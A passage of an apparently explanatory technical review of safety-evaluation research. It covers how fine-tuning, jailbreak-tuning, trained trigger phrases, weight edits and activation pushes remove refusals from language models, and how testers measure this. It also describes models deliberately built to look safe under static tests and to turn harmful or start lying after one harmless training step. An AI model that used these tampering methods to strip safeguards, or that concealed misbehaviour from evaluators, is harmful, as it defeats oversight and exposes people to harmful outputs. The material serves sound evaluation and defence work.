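| Prompt jailbreak | Complies | No retraining | No retraining |
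| Harmful fine-tuning | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
| Trained trigger phrase | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |

The trigger phrase has no effect on the original model, so the weakness comes from retraining and the phrase only activates it. A provider that blocks the phrase hides the weakness without removing it. In jailbreak-tuning, however, the added text may already work a little on the original model, and training makes it work much better.

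### Prompts that strengthen or weaken retraining

Murphy and colleagues found that jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better as fine-tuning attacks. The pattern held when they excluded jailbreaks that had scored zero as prompts, but few of the rest had a large effect without fine-tuning, so the evidence is limited.

The loss formula suggests a possible reason, which the study did not test. A prompt that already makes a harmful answer more likely leaves less for training to change. If a jailbreak raises the probability of the answer's first token from 0.001 to 0.1, the loss on that token falls from 6.9 to 2.3 before training begins. This can't be the whole explanation, because innocent style instructions had no effect as jailbreaks but still made fine-tuning of GPT-4o more harmful.

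Even strong prompts were less effective than the tuned attacks. The team tried three other published prompt attacks, one of them in four versions. No model reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.6 under these attacks, compared with scores of 0.8 or more after the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning. The gap may differ for newer models.

Because the correlation is across jailbreaks, testers can use it to choose which ones to train on. They can screen many jailbreaks as prompts with little effort, then fine-tune on the most effective ones. The correlation does not show that models with better resistance to prompts also resist fine-tuning better, which would require a comparison between models.

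Prompts can also counteract retraining. When Kabir and Tiganj told their retrained models to think about safety standards before answering harmful requests, the average harmfulness of the answers, rated on a scale of 1 to 5, fell.

| Model and training | Direct request | With the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reward | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, harmful examples | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, reward | 5.0 | 2.7 |
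| Llama, harmful examples | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The paper concludes that reward training leaves a model's recognition of harm in place and that training on harmful examples destroys it. The Qwen results fit this, but in Llama the instruction worked about equally well after both kinds of training. The models' answers to direct questions support the distinction better. The reward-trained versions of both models still classified harmful requests as violations that an assistant should refuse, much as the originals did, while the versions trained on harmful examples mostly did not. Russinovich and colleagues had found that Gemma's ratings of harm fell after reward training, so the result may depend on the model or on how researchers ask.

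A provider may be able to weaken the effects of retraining by adding a safety instruction to a service it controls. This does not protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can leave the instruction out.

### Predicting prompt attacks from tampering

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether tampering with a model could substitute for testing it against prompts that nobody has invented yet. Their main experiment was on unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge of hazardous biology. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of the model from each method, and added one published model, for a total of 65.

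The team then attacked every model in 11 ways and measured how much its score rose on multiple-choice questions about the removed subject. Five attacks searched for prompts that would work on any question. The other six tampered with the model. Two of these disturbed its activations (one of them at the input), one pruned weights, one fine-tuned it on harmless text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one using LoRA and the other updating all weights.

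Models that lost more of their protection to milder tampering (activation attacks, pruning or harmless fine-tuning) also tended to lose more to prompts. Fine-tuning on biology was less useful for ranking models by their vulnerability to prompts, but it gave a cautious upper estimate of how well prompt attacks would work. The better of the two biology attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

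Fine-tuning also took less computation. Che and colleagues report at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes through the model for each fine-tuning attack, compared with thousands of forward passes for the prompt searches guided by gradients. Passes can process different amounts of text, so these counts are only a rough guide to the difference in computation.

Predicting a prompt attack's success looks easier than it is when the attacks tested closely resemble each other. The success rates of the five prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, so any one of them predicted the others well. A harder test used a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team could not see. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted this attack's success, but less well. Biology fine-tuning was at least as successful as the private attack on 60 of the 65 models.

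The researchers also tried to predict the worst result that any prompt attack would achieve on a model. When they used four attacks as predictors, the correlation was 0.83 if tampering was one of the four and 0.77 if it was not. Including tampering did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack. Tampering therefore adds some information about rare, severe failures, but it improves predictions only modestly for a tester who already has several prompt attacks.

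The evidence on refusals is weaker. The team measured StrongREJECT scores for nine published variants of the same Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse. Fine-tuning scored higher than the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight, but not on the ninth, which its maker had trained to comply with everything. With only nine models, the researchers found no clear correlation between resistance to tampering and resistance to the prompt attacks.

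The upper estimate was also too low for Cascade, a stronger prompt attack that works over several turns of conversation. Results from Cascade, a private method from the company Haize Labs, correlated with the tampering results, but single-turn tampering was generally no more successful than Cascade. An upper estimate from fine-tuning may therefore be too low for an attacker who can hold a long conversation.

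All the models in the study descend from one 8-billion-parameter model, and 64 of the 65 come from eight training methods, so they are far from independent cases. The predictions also transferred poorly between tests. The extent to which tampering restored a model's score on the original biology questions did little to predict its results on a different biology evaluation from the institute.

### Models hardened against fine-tuning

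Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used attacks that involve no fine-tuning on models that already had a defence against harmful fine-tuning. One defence, TAR, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Another, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. One attack supplied the first words of a compliant answer, which leaves the weights unchanged. The other edited the weights directly to remove a refusal direction. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

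| Test | Defence | No attack | Supplied opening | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

Almost all of the damage came from the weight edit, which is itself a form of tampering. The main result is therefore that a model can resist one way of changing its weights and fail under another. The supplied opening raised the rates by less than ten percentage points, but it had little effect on the undefended model too, so it can't show whether the defences help against effective prompts.

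Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the weight edit and counted a request as answered if any version succeeded, so the rates for the edit need a correction. When they chose one version in advance, SEAM still failed on 58% of the BeaverTails requests and 84% of the AdvBench requests, so extra attempts don't explain its failure. For TAR, the rates fell to 6% and 30%.

TAR's resistance is uncertain for other reasons too. The paper gives two different success rates for it under the full search on HarmBench, 33% in one place and 77% in another. The TAR model also scored 47% on MMLU, compared with 68% for the undefended model, so some of its apparent safety may come from a general loss of ability.

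A separate experiment used BeaverTails to compare fine-tuning with the weight edit on the same models. It included ART, a new defence that trains a model against the weight edit.

| Defence | Harmful fine-tuning | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% |

ART helped against the weight edit but not against fine-tuning. TAR helped against both, but more against the attack it was designed for. TAR's 83% under the weight edit is far above the 26% in the main experiment, so its protection probably depends a good deal on the details of the training.

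### When resistance to one attack carries over

A model that resists prompt attacks well may still be vulnerable to retraining. In the unlearning experiment by Che and colleagues, the method that best balanced forgetting with general ability left a model that answered 26% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised this to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

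It is more plausible to infer resistance to prompts from resistance to fine-tuning than the other way round. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, argues that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could support a safety case even for a model whose weights stay private, because fine-tuning brings out harmful abilities at least as well as any other method, including abilities hidden behind an unknown trigger phrase. If that is right, a model that withstands fine-tuning should also withstand prompts.

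Nobody has tested this properly, because the test requires a useful model that resists fine-tuning attacks. In the study by Che and colleagues, only TAR models resisted most of these attacks, and they had trouble writing fluently. The best of them scored 1.2 out of 10 on the MT-Bench conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original model. A model that writes this poorly would resist prompts anyway. The Cascade results also show that fine-tuning does not always bring out more than prompts do.

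A successful tampering attack does not prove that a prompt could also make the model give harmful answers. If the model is hosted and customers cannot retrain it, the attack is a reason to search harder for such prompts and to be less reassured when none are found. A successful attack on an open-weight model is direct evidence of risk, because an attacker can tamper with the model in the same way.

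Attackers who have the weights can also combine methods, so testing each one separately may miss the worst case. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, Kuo and colleagues measured a success rate of 20% with the supplied opening, 41% with the weight edit and 80% with both.

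## Why tests of an unchanged model cannot settle the matter

Two models can give the same answer to every possible input and still behave differently after the same training step. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved this for a simplified network and then built language models that behave in much the same way. Even a perfect score before retraining therefore cannot guarantee that a model will still refuse harmful requests afterwards.

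### Static and post-update alignment

The paper starts from a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a request and an answer that the model must not give. A model is statically aligned if it gives none of the forbidden answers with its weights as they are. Post-update alignment means that it still gives none after someone has trained it on a particular dataset. If the weights are *θ* and the dataset is *V*, one training step produces the weights

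$$\theta^{+} = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta; V)$$

where *α* is the size of the step. The paper calls a model robust to *V* if it gives no forbidden answer after one such step, whatever the step size.

A model that passes this test could still start giving harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning, which takes many steps. In the two-weight example, based on the argument of Springer and colleagues, the first step of harmless training did not damage the model's refusals, but later steps did.

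### An example with two weights

Two versions of the model *f*(*x*) = *w*₂ · *w*₁ · *x* have weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) of (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Both products equal 1, so both versions return every input unchanged, and comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

Now train each version for one step to give 1.1 at *x* = 1. The loss is half the squared error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 w_1 - 1.1)^2$$

Both versions start with an error of −0.1. The gradient for *w*₁ is −0.1 × *w*₂, and the gradient for *w*₂ is −0.1 × *w*₁. With a step size of 0.1, each weight therefore grows by 0.01 times the other weight.

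| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output at *x* = 1 before | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after | (1.01, 1.01) | (10.001, 0.2) |
| Output at *x* = 1 after | 1.02 | 2.00 |

The first version moves a little towards the target, while the second goes far past it. The second version's large weight makes the gradient for its small weight large, then multiplies the resulting change. If outputs of 2 or more at *x* = 1 were forbidden, both versions would pass every static test, but the second would fail after one training step.

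The paper's definition is stricter than this comparison because it covers every step size. The first version also reaches 2 at a step size of about 4.1, roughly 40 times larger, so neither version is robust by that definition. Bakman and colleagues reason that a large step may damage a model's abilities but should not teach it behaviour it previously avoided. It is more useful for a tester to know that two identical-looking models can respond so differently to a step of the same size.

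### The theorem and its conditions

According to the theorem, for any non-empty set of forbidden pairs and any non-empty update dataset, static alignment does not imply post-update alignment, and no black-box test can certify post-update alignment. In a black-box test, the tester only sends inputs and reads outputs, and the result holds even with unlimited attempts.

The proof does to a network's last layer what the example does to a single number. It writes the layer as a product of two matrices, *W*₂*W*₁, and inserts an invertible matrix *A* and its inverse:

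$$(W_2 A)(A^{-1} W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

The outputs stay exactly the same, but the gradients change. In the example, *A* is the number 0.1. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose *A* so that one training step makes the network give a chosen forbidden answer. The construction needs four conditions:

- The layer has at least two inputs, and there are at least two hidden units between *W*₁ and *W*₂.
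- The model makes some error on the update data, since otherwise the gradient is zero and nothing changes.
- The sum of the update inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it, is not at right angles to the forbidden input.
- After multiplication by *W*₁, that sum and the forbidden input do not lie along the same line.

The two-weight example illustrates the theorem but does not meet these conditions, because it has only one hidden unit. Rescaling its weights can produce any output above 1.02 after training, but none below. With two or more units, *A* can also mix them, so any output is possible.

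The proof covers a narrower case than retraining a chatbot. The network outputs a single number, training changes only its last two matrices, and the loss is squared error, although the researchers say the argument extends to other losses. The choice of *A* also depends on the update data, the step size and the forbidden answer. The theorem therefore shows that every update has some dangerous twin model, which is weaker than showing that a single twin is dangerous under every update.

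More testing cannot overcome this limit, because no number of tests can distinguish two models whose outputs are identical. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives a different limit, for behaviour that only rare inputs trigger, which more testing can overcome. If one test input in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, about 30,000 random tests give a 95% chance of seeing it.

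A second theorem shows that a model with *h* hidden units can hide up to *h* − 1 forbidden answers and release them all in one training step. To test this on a language model, the team counted how many random strings Llama-3.2-3B could hide before a training step and reveal after it. The number grew roughly in line with the size of the LoRA adapter. The experiment varied only the adapter on one model, so it does not show that larger models can hide more, although the paper describes the result as hidden misbehaviour growing with model scale.

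### One harmless training step

In their main experiment, Bakman and colleagues compared ordinary and deliberately fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model for a single step on harmless data. The table shows the share of answers to AdvBench prompts that a safety classifier judged safe, so higher is better. The first Alpaca row uses the 32 examples that the fragile models were built to react to.

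| Data for the training step | Llama, ordinary | Llama, fragile | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.948 |
| Alpaca | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.809 | 0.044 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.851 | 0.232 |
| Dolly | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.788 | 0.080 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.786 | 0.853 |

Before the retraining step, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the ordinary one, so a tester choosing between them by this score would have picked the fragile one.

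The fragility carried over to other everyday requests but hardly at all to mathematics problems, though this exception depends on the step size. In a fragile Llama built for a step ten times larger, one step on mathematics data raised the average harmfulness of its answers to AdvBench from 1.0 to 4.9 on a scale of 1 to 5. The ordinary Llama stayed at 1.1. A tester who tries only one harmless dataset and one step size could therefore miss the problem.

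Longer training repaired only part of the damage. After 200 steps, the fragile Llama from the table scored 0.185 with the original Alpaca examples and 0.317 with the others. But the researchers could not make a model fragile to every step size. The Llama built for a step ten times smaller scored only 0.54 on AdvBench before any update, so a static test would have detected the problem.

Bakman and colleagues found the same pattern with other kinds of behaviour. One fragile Llama answered 55% of a set of trivia questions correctly before the step and 6% afterwards, because it had started to lie. Another was supposed to withhold information about invented authors. It revealed none of this information before the step and all of it afterwards, while its scores on questions about real authors and world facts barely changed.

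The paper reports no such check of ability for the models that stopped refusing, and a safety classifier can mistake a broken model for a harmful one. That is unlikely to explain much here, because a second judge, which gave its top score only to answers that fully carried out the request, rated the fragile Llama's AdvBench answers at 1.3 out of 5 before the Alpaca step and 4.6 after it.

Unlike the twins in the theorem, the ordinary and fragile language models do not give identical answers, so a thorough enough static test might tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues accept this but reply that whoever builds a fragile model can make it behave well on any fixed set of test questions. This is a serious problem for public benchmarks, but less so for a tester who keeps the questions secret.

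### What access to the weights adds

The theorem applies to testers who can only query the unchanged model. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certifying a model requires examining its weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after an update. The most direct method is to retrain a copy and test it. Anyone with the weights can do this, and customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can do it without seeing them.

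Inspecting the weights without training is less reliable. It would work in the two-weight example, because the gradient for *w*₂ is ten times larger in the second version than in the first. But *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, in models with this kind of symmetry, rescaling can put the components' gradients in any order of size without changing any output. A large gradient is therefore poor evidence of what a component contributes to the model's current answers, though it does affect the next training step.

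The same symmetry exists in transformers. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) shows that two rescaled transformers with identical outputs stop matching after an update under any standard training algorithm. *Symmetry-invariant optimization in deep networks* (2015) had already described the problem for plain gradient descent. According to the 2026 paper, the two models train identically if a developer first converts the weights, and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, to a standard form. In the example, this would mean replacing (10, 0.1) with (1, 1). This conversion would probably not protect against the fragile language models, because they are not rescaled copies of ordinary ones.

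Someone who has a model's weights can also change its activations while it runs. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built altered versions of three small models that refused harmful requests in normal use but complied after a small change to the activations in one middle layer. Reading the activations without changing them did not expose the altered models, because a classifier that used activations to distinguish refusals from compliant answers gave the original and altered models almost the same scores. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the original model first, then the figure for the altered one.

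| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, no intervention | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Harmful answers after a targeted push | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 17, 5 | 25, 5 |

Random pushes of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time. The researchers had built the altered models to fail when pushed, so the second row is partly expected. The fine-tuning result is more informative because the altered models also failed sooner when fine-tuned on harmful data from a source not used to build them. The researchers checked only every five steps, so the altered models may have failed even earlier than the table shows.

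A prompt attack can also be used to distinguish the two versions of Llama. On 25 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 52% of the time with the altered version and 16% with the original. But it used the model's gradients to find its prompts, so it too needed access to the weights.

Outside evaluators rarely have that access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations today are black-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the fullest level of access, which lets evaluators read activations and gradients and fine-tune the model with their own methods. This level carries the greatest security risk, because evaluators might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators work through an interface, or by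 inviting them on site.

### How fragile ordinary models are

Bakman and colleagues leave open whether normal training ever produces models that fail after one harmless update. Their ordinary Llama was stable in every test of refusals, but their ordinary Mistral was less stable. When the step was ten times larger, one update on Dolly raised the average harmfulness of Mistral's AdvBench answers from 1.6 to 4.2 out of 5. Some of this increase may come from the judge scoring damaged text incorrectly, since a step of that size on Alpaca broke the model.

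Jiang and colleagues looked for hidden weaknesses in four publicly released, safety-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no large ones. The clearest sign of a weakness was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a push in a harmful direction and 8 of 60 after a random push. These results don't suggest that such weaknesses are common, but four models are too few to show that they are rare.

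Extreme fragility is mainly a concern for people who fine-tune a model from a source they do not trust, because a malicious supplier could build it in on purpose.

Even with ordinary models, safety scores measured before retraining can be misleading about what retraining will do. When Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 extra refusal training, the two resulting versions gave no harmful answers before fine-tuning, so both looked slightly safer than the original. But after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the version with less extra refusal training was the most harmful of the three.

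## How to test a model by retraining it

When a tester retrains a copy of a model and measures it, the result depends on the data, the training settings, the number of attempts and the judge. Two careful testers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to standardise these choices, and used it to run nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters.

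### Choosing whose retraining to imitate

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares claims about models with the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. Anyone making a claim about retraining should likewise state who does the retraining, what they can change and how hard they try.

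| Situation | Who retrains the model | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A company adapts a model for its own product | Its own engineers | The planned training, repeated several times |
| A provider offers hosted fine-tuning | Customers, on data the provider can inspect | Harmless data, harmful data, mixtures of the two, and jailbreak-tuning |
| A developer publishes a model's weights | Anyone, by any method | All of these, plus direct changes to weights and activations |

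TamperBench covers the last situation. It assumes an attacker who has full access to the weights and wants a model that complies with harmful requests but remains capable. Testing only fine-tuning attacks would miss other methods open to this attacker. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

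### Measuring the original model

The tester first measures the original model's harmfulness and utility, using the same requests, judge and sampling method as after retraining. A low harmfulness score can result from incoherent answers as well as refusals. The base version of Mistral-7B had a StrongREJECT score of 0.31, less than half that of the instruction-tuned version. When Hossain and colleagues read ten of the base model's answers, they found one refusal and four incoherent replies. After retraining with LoRA, it answered all ten requests, so some of the rise in its score probably came from learning to answer questions at all.

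Of the 21 models, eight are base models, eight are post-trained models, and five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) says that the models' built-in safeguards "could all be defeated". That is a fair summary for the 13 models with post-training, but base models have few safeguards.

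### Retraining in several ways

Eight of TamperBench's nine attacks are forms of fine-tuning. Two train on harmless text and two on harmful examples, with one attack in each pair using LoRA and the other updating all the weights. Another trains on harmful examples in French, and the other three are forms of jailbreak-tuning. The ninth attack leaves the weights unchanged and searches for input vectors that make the model comply. The table shows the average StrongREJECT score across the 21 models for six of the attacks.

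| Attack | Average score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning that sets helpfulness against refusal | 0.84 |
| Harmful examples, all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful examples, LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a fixed, unrelated text | 0.79 |
| Harmful examples in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a style instruction | 0.76 |

The form of jailbreak-tuning that sets helpfulness against refusal was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. A tester who ran only that attack would have underestimated the worst case for the other seven.

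Hossain and colleagues found that jailbreak-tuning's average lead over plain harmful examples was only 0.02, whereas Murphy and colleagues had found a gap of more than 0.4 for GPT-4o. Hossain and colleagues probably found a smaller gap because jailbreak-tuning loses its advantage with enough training, and they searched for the most damaging settings for every fine-tuning attack.

That search matters because the same attack can fail with one group of settings and succeed with another. TamperBench ran 40 trials for each model and fine-tuning attack, or 320 training runs per model across the eight attacks, and used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. It did not search for settings for the input-vector attack, because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run. That attack did comparatively little damage to the models with 7 to 8 billion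 parameters, but this may be partly because its settings were not searched.

### Discarding runs that ruin the model

With no limit on how much ability the model could lose, the search for the highest StrongREJECT score selected the broken version of Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro had fallen from 59% to 18%. Guessing gives about 10%, because questions on that test have up to ten possible answers.

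TamperBench excludes runs in which the model's accuracy falls by more than 10% of its starting value. For example, a model that starts with an accuracy of 45% must keep at least 40.5%. TamperBench then picks the remaining run with the highest StrongREJECT score.

| Run | Accuracy after retraining | StrongREJECT score | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 0.84 | Yes |
| B | 30% | 0.90 | No |

Run B has the higher score but has lost a third of its accuracy, so the model's result is 0.84. A tester who misread the limit as ten percentage points would accept any accuracy down to 35%.

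Accuracy is itself an estimate. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, which at 45% accuracy gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{560}} \approx 0.021$$

or about two percentage points. A run with a true accuracy of 39% would therefore measure 40.5% or more nearly one time in four. In a search with many trials, a few damaged models can pass by luck, so the tester should check the winning run again on new questions.

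Strict grading can cause the opposite error. One model in the study didn't give the letter of its chosen answer in 22% of responses, often writing out the answer instead. A more flexible grader raised its measured accuracy from 18% to 24%. Without the second grader, a tester might discard a run that had mainly changed the format of the model's answers.

The 10% limit is also a choice. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. An attacker who wants abusive messages may accept a less knowledgeable model than an attacker who wants technical instructions would. Reporting results at several limits lets readers judge both cases.

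### Reporting results on new requests

Choosing the highest-scoring of 40 runs favours runs whose scores were raised by luck. Suppose all 40 have a true StrongREJECT score of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 40 measured scores will average about 0.84, although no run is better than the others. If the tester measures that run on a second set of requests, its score will average 0.80.

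Run A's score of 0.84 could be inflated in this way. The tester should use one set of requests to choose the settings and another to measure the result, and neither set should overlap with the training data. If run A scores 0.80 on the second set, the tester should report 0.80.

Hossain and colleagues don't describe a second set, so their highest scores are probably slightly inflated. An error of a few hundredths cannot explain scores above 0.74 in models that started near zero, but it could affect comparisons between models or attacks with similar scores.

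A result of zero also needs care. Suppose a retrained model gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful requests. If its true rate of harmful answers is *p* and the requests are independent, the probability of this result is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

A model that fails on 1% of requests has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent tests without a failure. In general, zero failures in *n* independent tests rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests. Rewording the same 30 requests ten times does not give 300 independent tests, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

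### What TamperBench found

At least one attack on each of the 21 models, including the five with added defences, produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within the utility limit. The highest scores for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90.

Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness, but much less. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two harmless attacks averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious ones. The search chose the most harmful result for harmless training too, so a typical customer should not expect 0.35. The harmless data was also text from books, and a company with question-and-answer data could get a better or worse result.

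The two larger models tested were no safer than their smaller versions. Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials on each, using LoRA and only 64 harmful examples, compared with 1,350 examples in the main experiment. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8B version. Under jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89. These results cover only two large models, but they give no reason to expect larger models to be better at refusing harmful requests after retraining.

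Very small models sometimes had lower harmfulness scores. Under the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The two models refused at similar rates, 12% and 10%, and the smaller one scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

Post-training had no consistent effect on resistance. After the malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B refused 15% of requests and its base version refused 9%. The instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model refused 12%, but its base version refused 20%. So a tester cannot assume that a model with more safety training will keep more of its refusals.

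Using a different judge changed the scores but not these comparisons within families. With a judge that the StrongREJECT team had trained to reproduce its ratings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks instead of 0.85. A ranking should therefore use scores from only one judge.

### Why repeated tests disagree

Retraining the same model on the same data can give different results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly and saved 150 retrained versions. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, which set random choices such as the order of examples. They then gave each version the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench.

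In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of requests after training with one random seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Randomness in both the training and the answers caused this difference. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores, and these scores generally varied more for retrained models than for the originals. One retrained Llama refused to write racist abuse in one test and wrote it in another.

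The researchers still found that harmfulness rose substantially with every combination of model and dataset, so the randomness did not hide the main effect. Randomness is a bigger problem when comparing two defences whose results differ by a few percentage points.

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The retrained Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral showed no clear difference. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every temperature that users can choose.

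In a control experiment, training Llama on its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly caused much less harm than training it on the datasets' answers. The content or format of the datasets' answers was therefore a more important cause of the harm than retraining itself.

In a later study from the same institute, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that an automatic judge can mistake a useless answer for a harmful one. They trained four models on ordinary tasks and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. Training on multiple-choice science questions raised the measured rate of harmful answers from 27% to 49% for Qwen3-4B and from 7% to 36% for Qwen3-8B. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that training on short answers had taught models to respond to harmful requests with a single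 letter or word. The judge labelled many of these responses unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help an attacker.

The choice of requests could also reverse the conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on a set of more clearly harmful requests from BeaverTails. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether answers are coherent and putting some safety questions in the format of the training task. For example, a model trained to choose between four options should also be tested on harmful requests that offer four options.

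The two studies had different results for longer training. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed high with more passes through the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually fell in the first one or two passes and then improved. Testing an early version is therefore a poor substitute for testing the version the company will release.

### How small changes overturn claims of durability

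Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two defences that, according to their developers, withstood long fine-tuning. One, RepNoise, tries to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into random noise. Its developers reported that a defended Llama 2 still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their program always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three settings, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

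The other defence was a version of TAR that aimed to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Before the attacks, the defended model answered about 25% of four-option questions correctly, the same as guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the original model's accuracy. Switching to a more widely used training program made the attacks on both defences more consistent.

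Researchers didn't even need retraining to find the knowledge that remained in an earlier version of the TAR model. The usual test, which checks which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, missed this knowledge and showed the model doing no better than guessing. When the researchers put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, accuracy rose above 45%.

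Averages can also hide a successful attack. TAR's developers reported an average over 28 attacks, but 20 of them were variations of the same training on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, and both broke the defence. If two attacks succeed completely and 26 fail, the average success rate is 7%, although an attacker needs only one that works. A security test should therefore report the worst result as well as the average.

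Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, address a different weakness, which is that a test at the end of training does not show how long a model resisted. Every 100 training steps, they measure safety *S*, the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, and general ability *C*. They multiply the two and calculate the area under the resulting curve. Dividing the area by the length of training *T* gives an average:

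$$R = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

Suppose two models start with a product of 0.5 and end at 0.2 after 500 steps. One stays at 0.5 until step 400 and then falls steadily, while the other falls steadily to 0.2 by step 100 and stays there. Their averages over the 500 steps are 0.47 and 0.23, but testing only at the start and end would give the same result for both.

This measure is better for estimating how much work an attack takes than for estimating the worst case, because an attacker can stop training whenever the model is most useful. A model that never learned the hazardous answers also counts as safe. An undefended Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters ranked above all three defended versions of Llama-3-8B, possibly more because it lacked this knowledge than because it resisted retraining.

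### A minimum test for ordinary fine-tuning

A company that adapts a model for its own product does not need 320 training runs. It controls the training, so its main question is whether the copy it plans to release is less safe than the original. If it will also publish the weights or let customers retrain the model, it needs the harmful and jailbreak-tuning tests as well. For ordinary use, the studies above support the following minimum:

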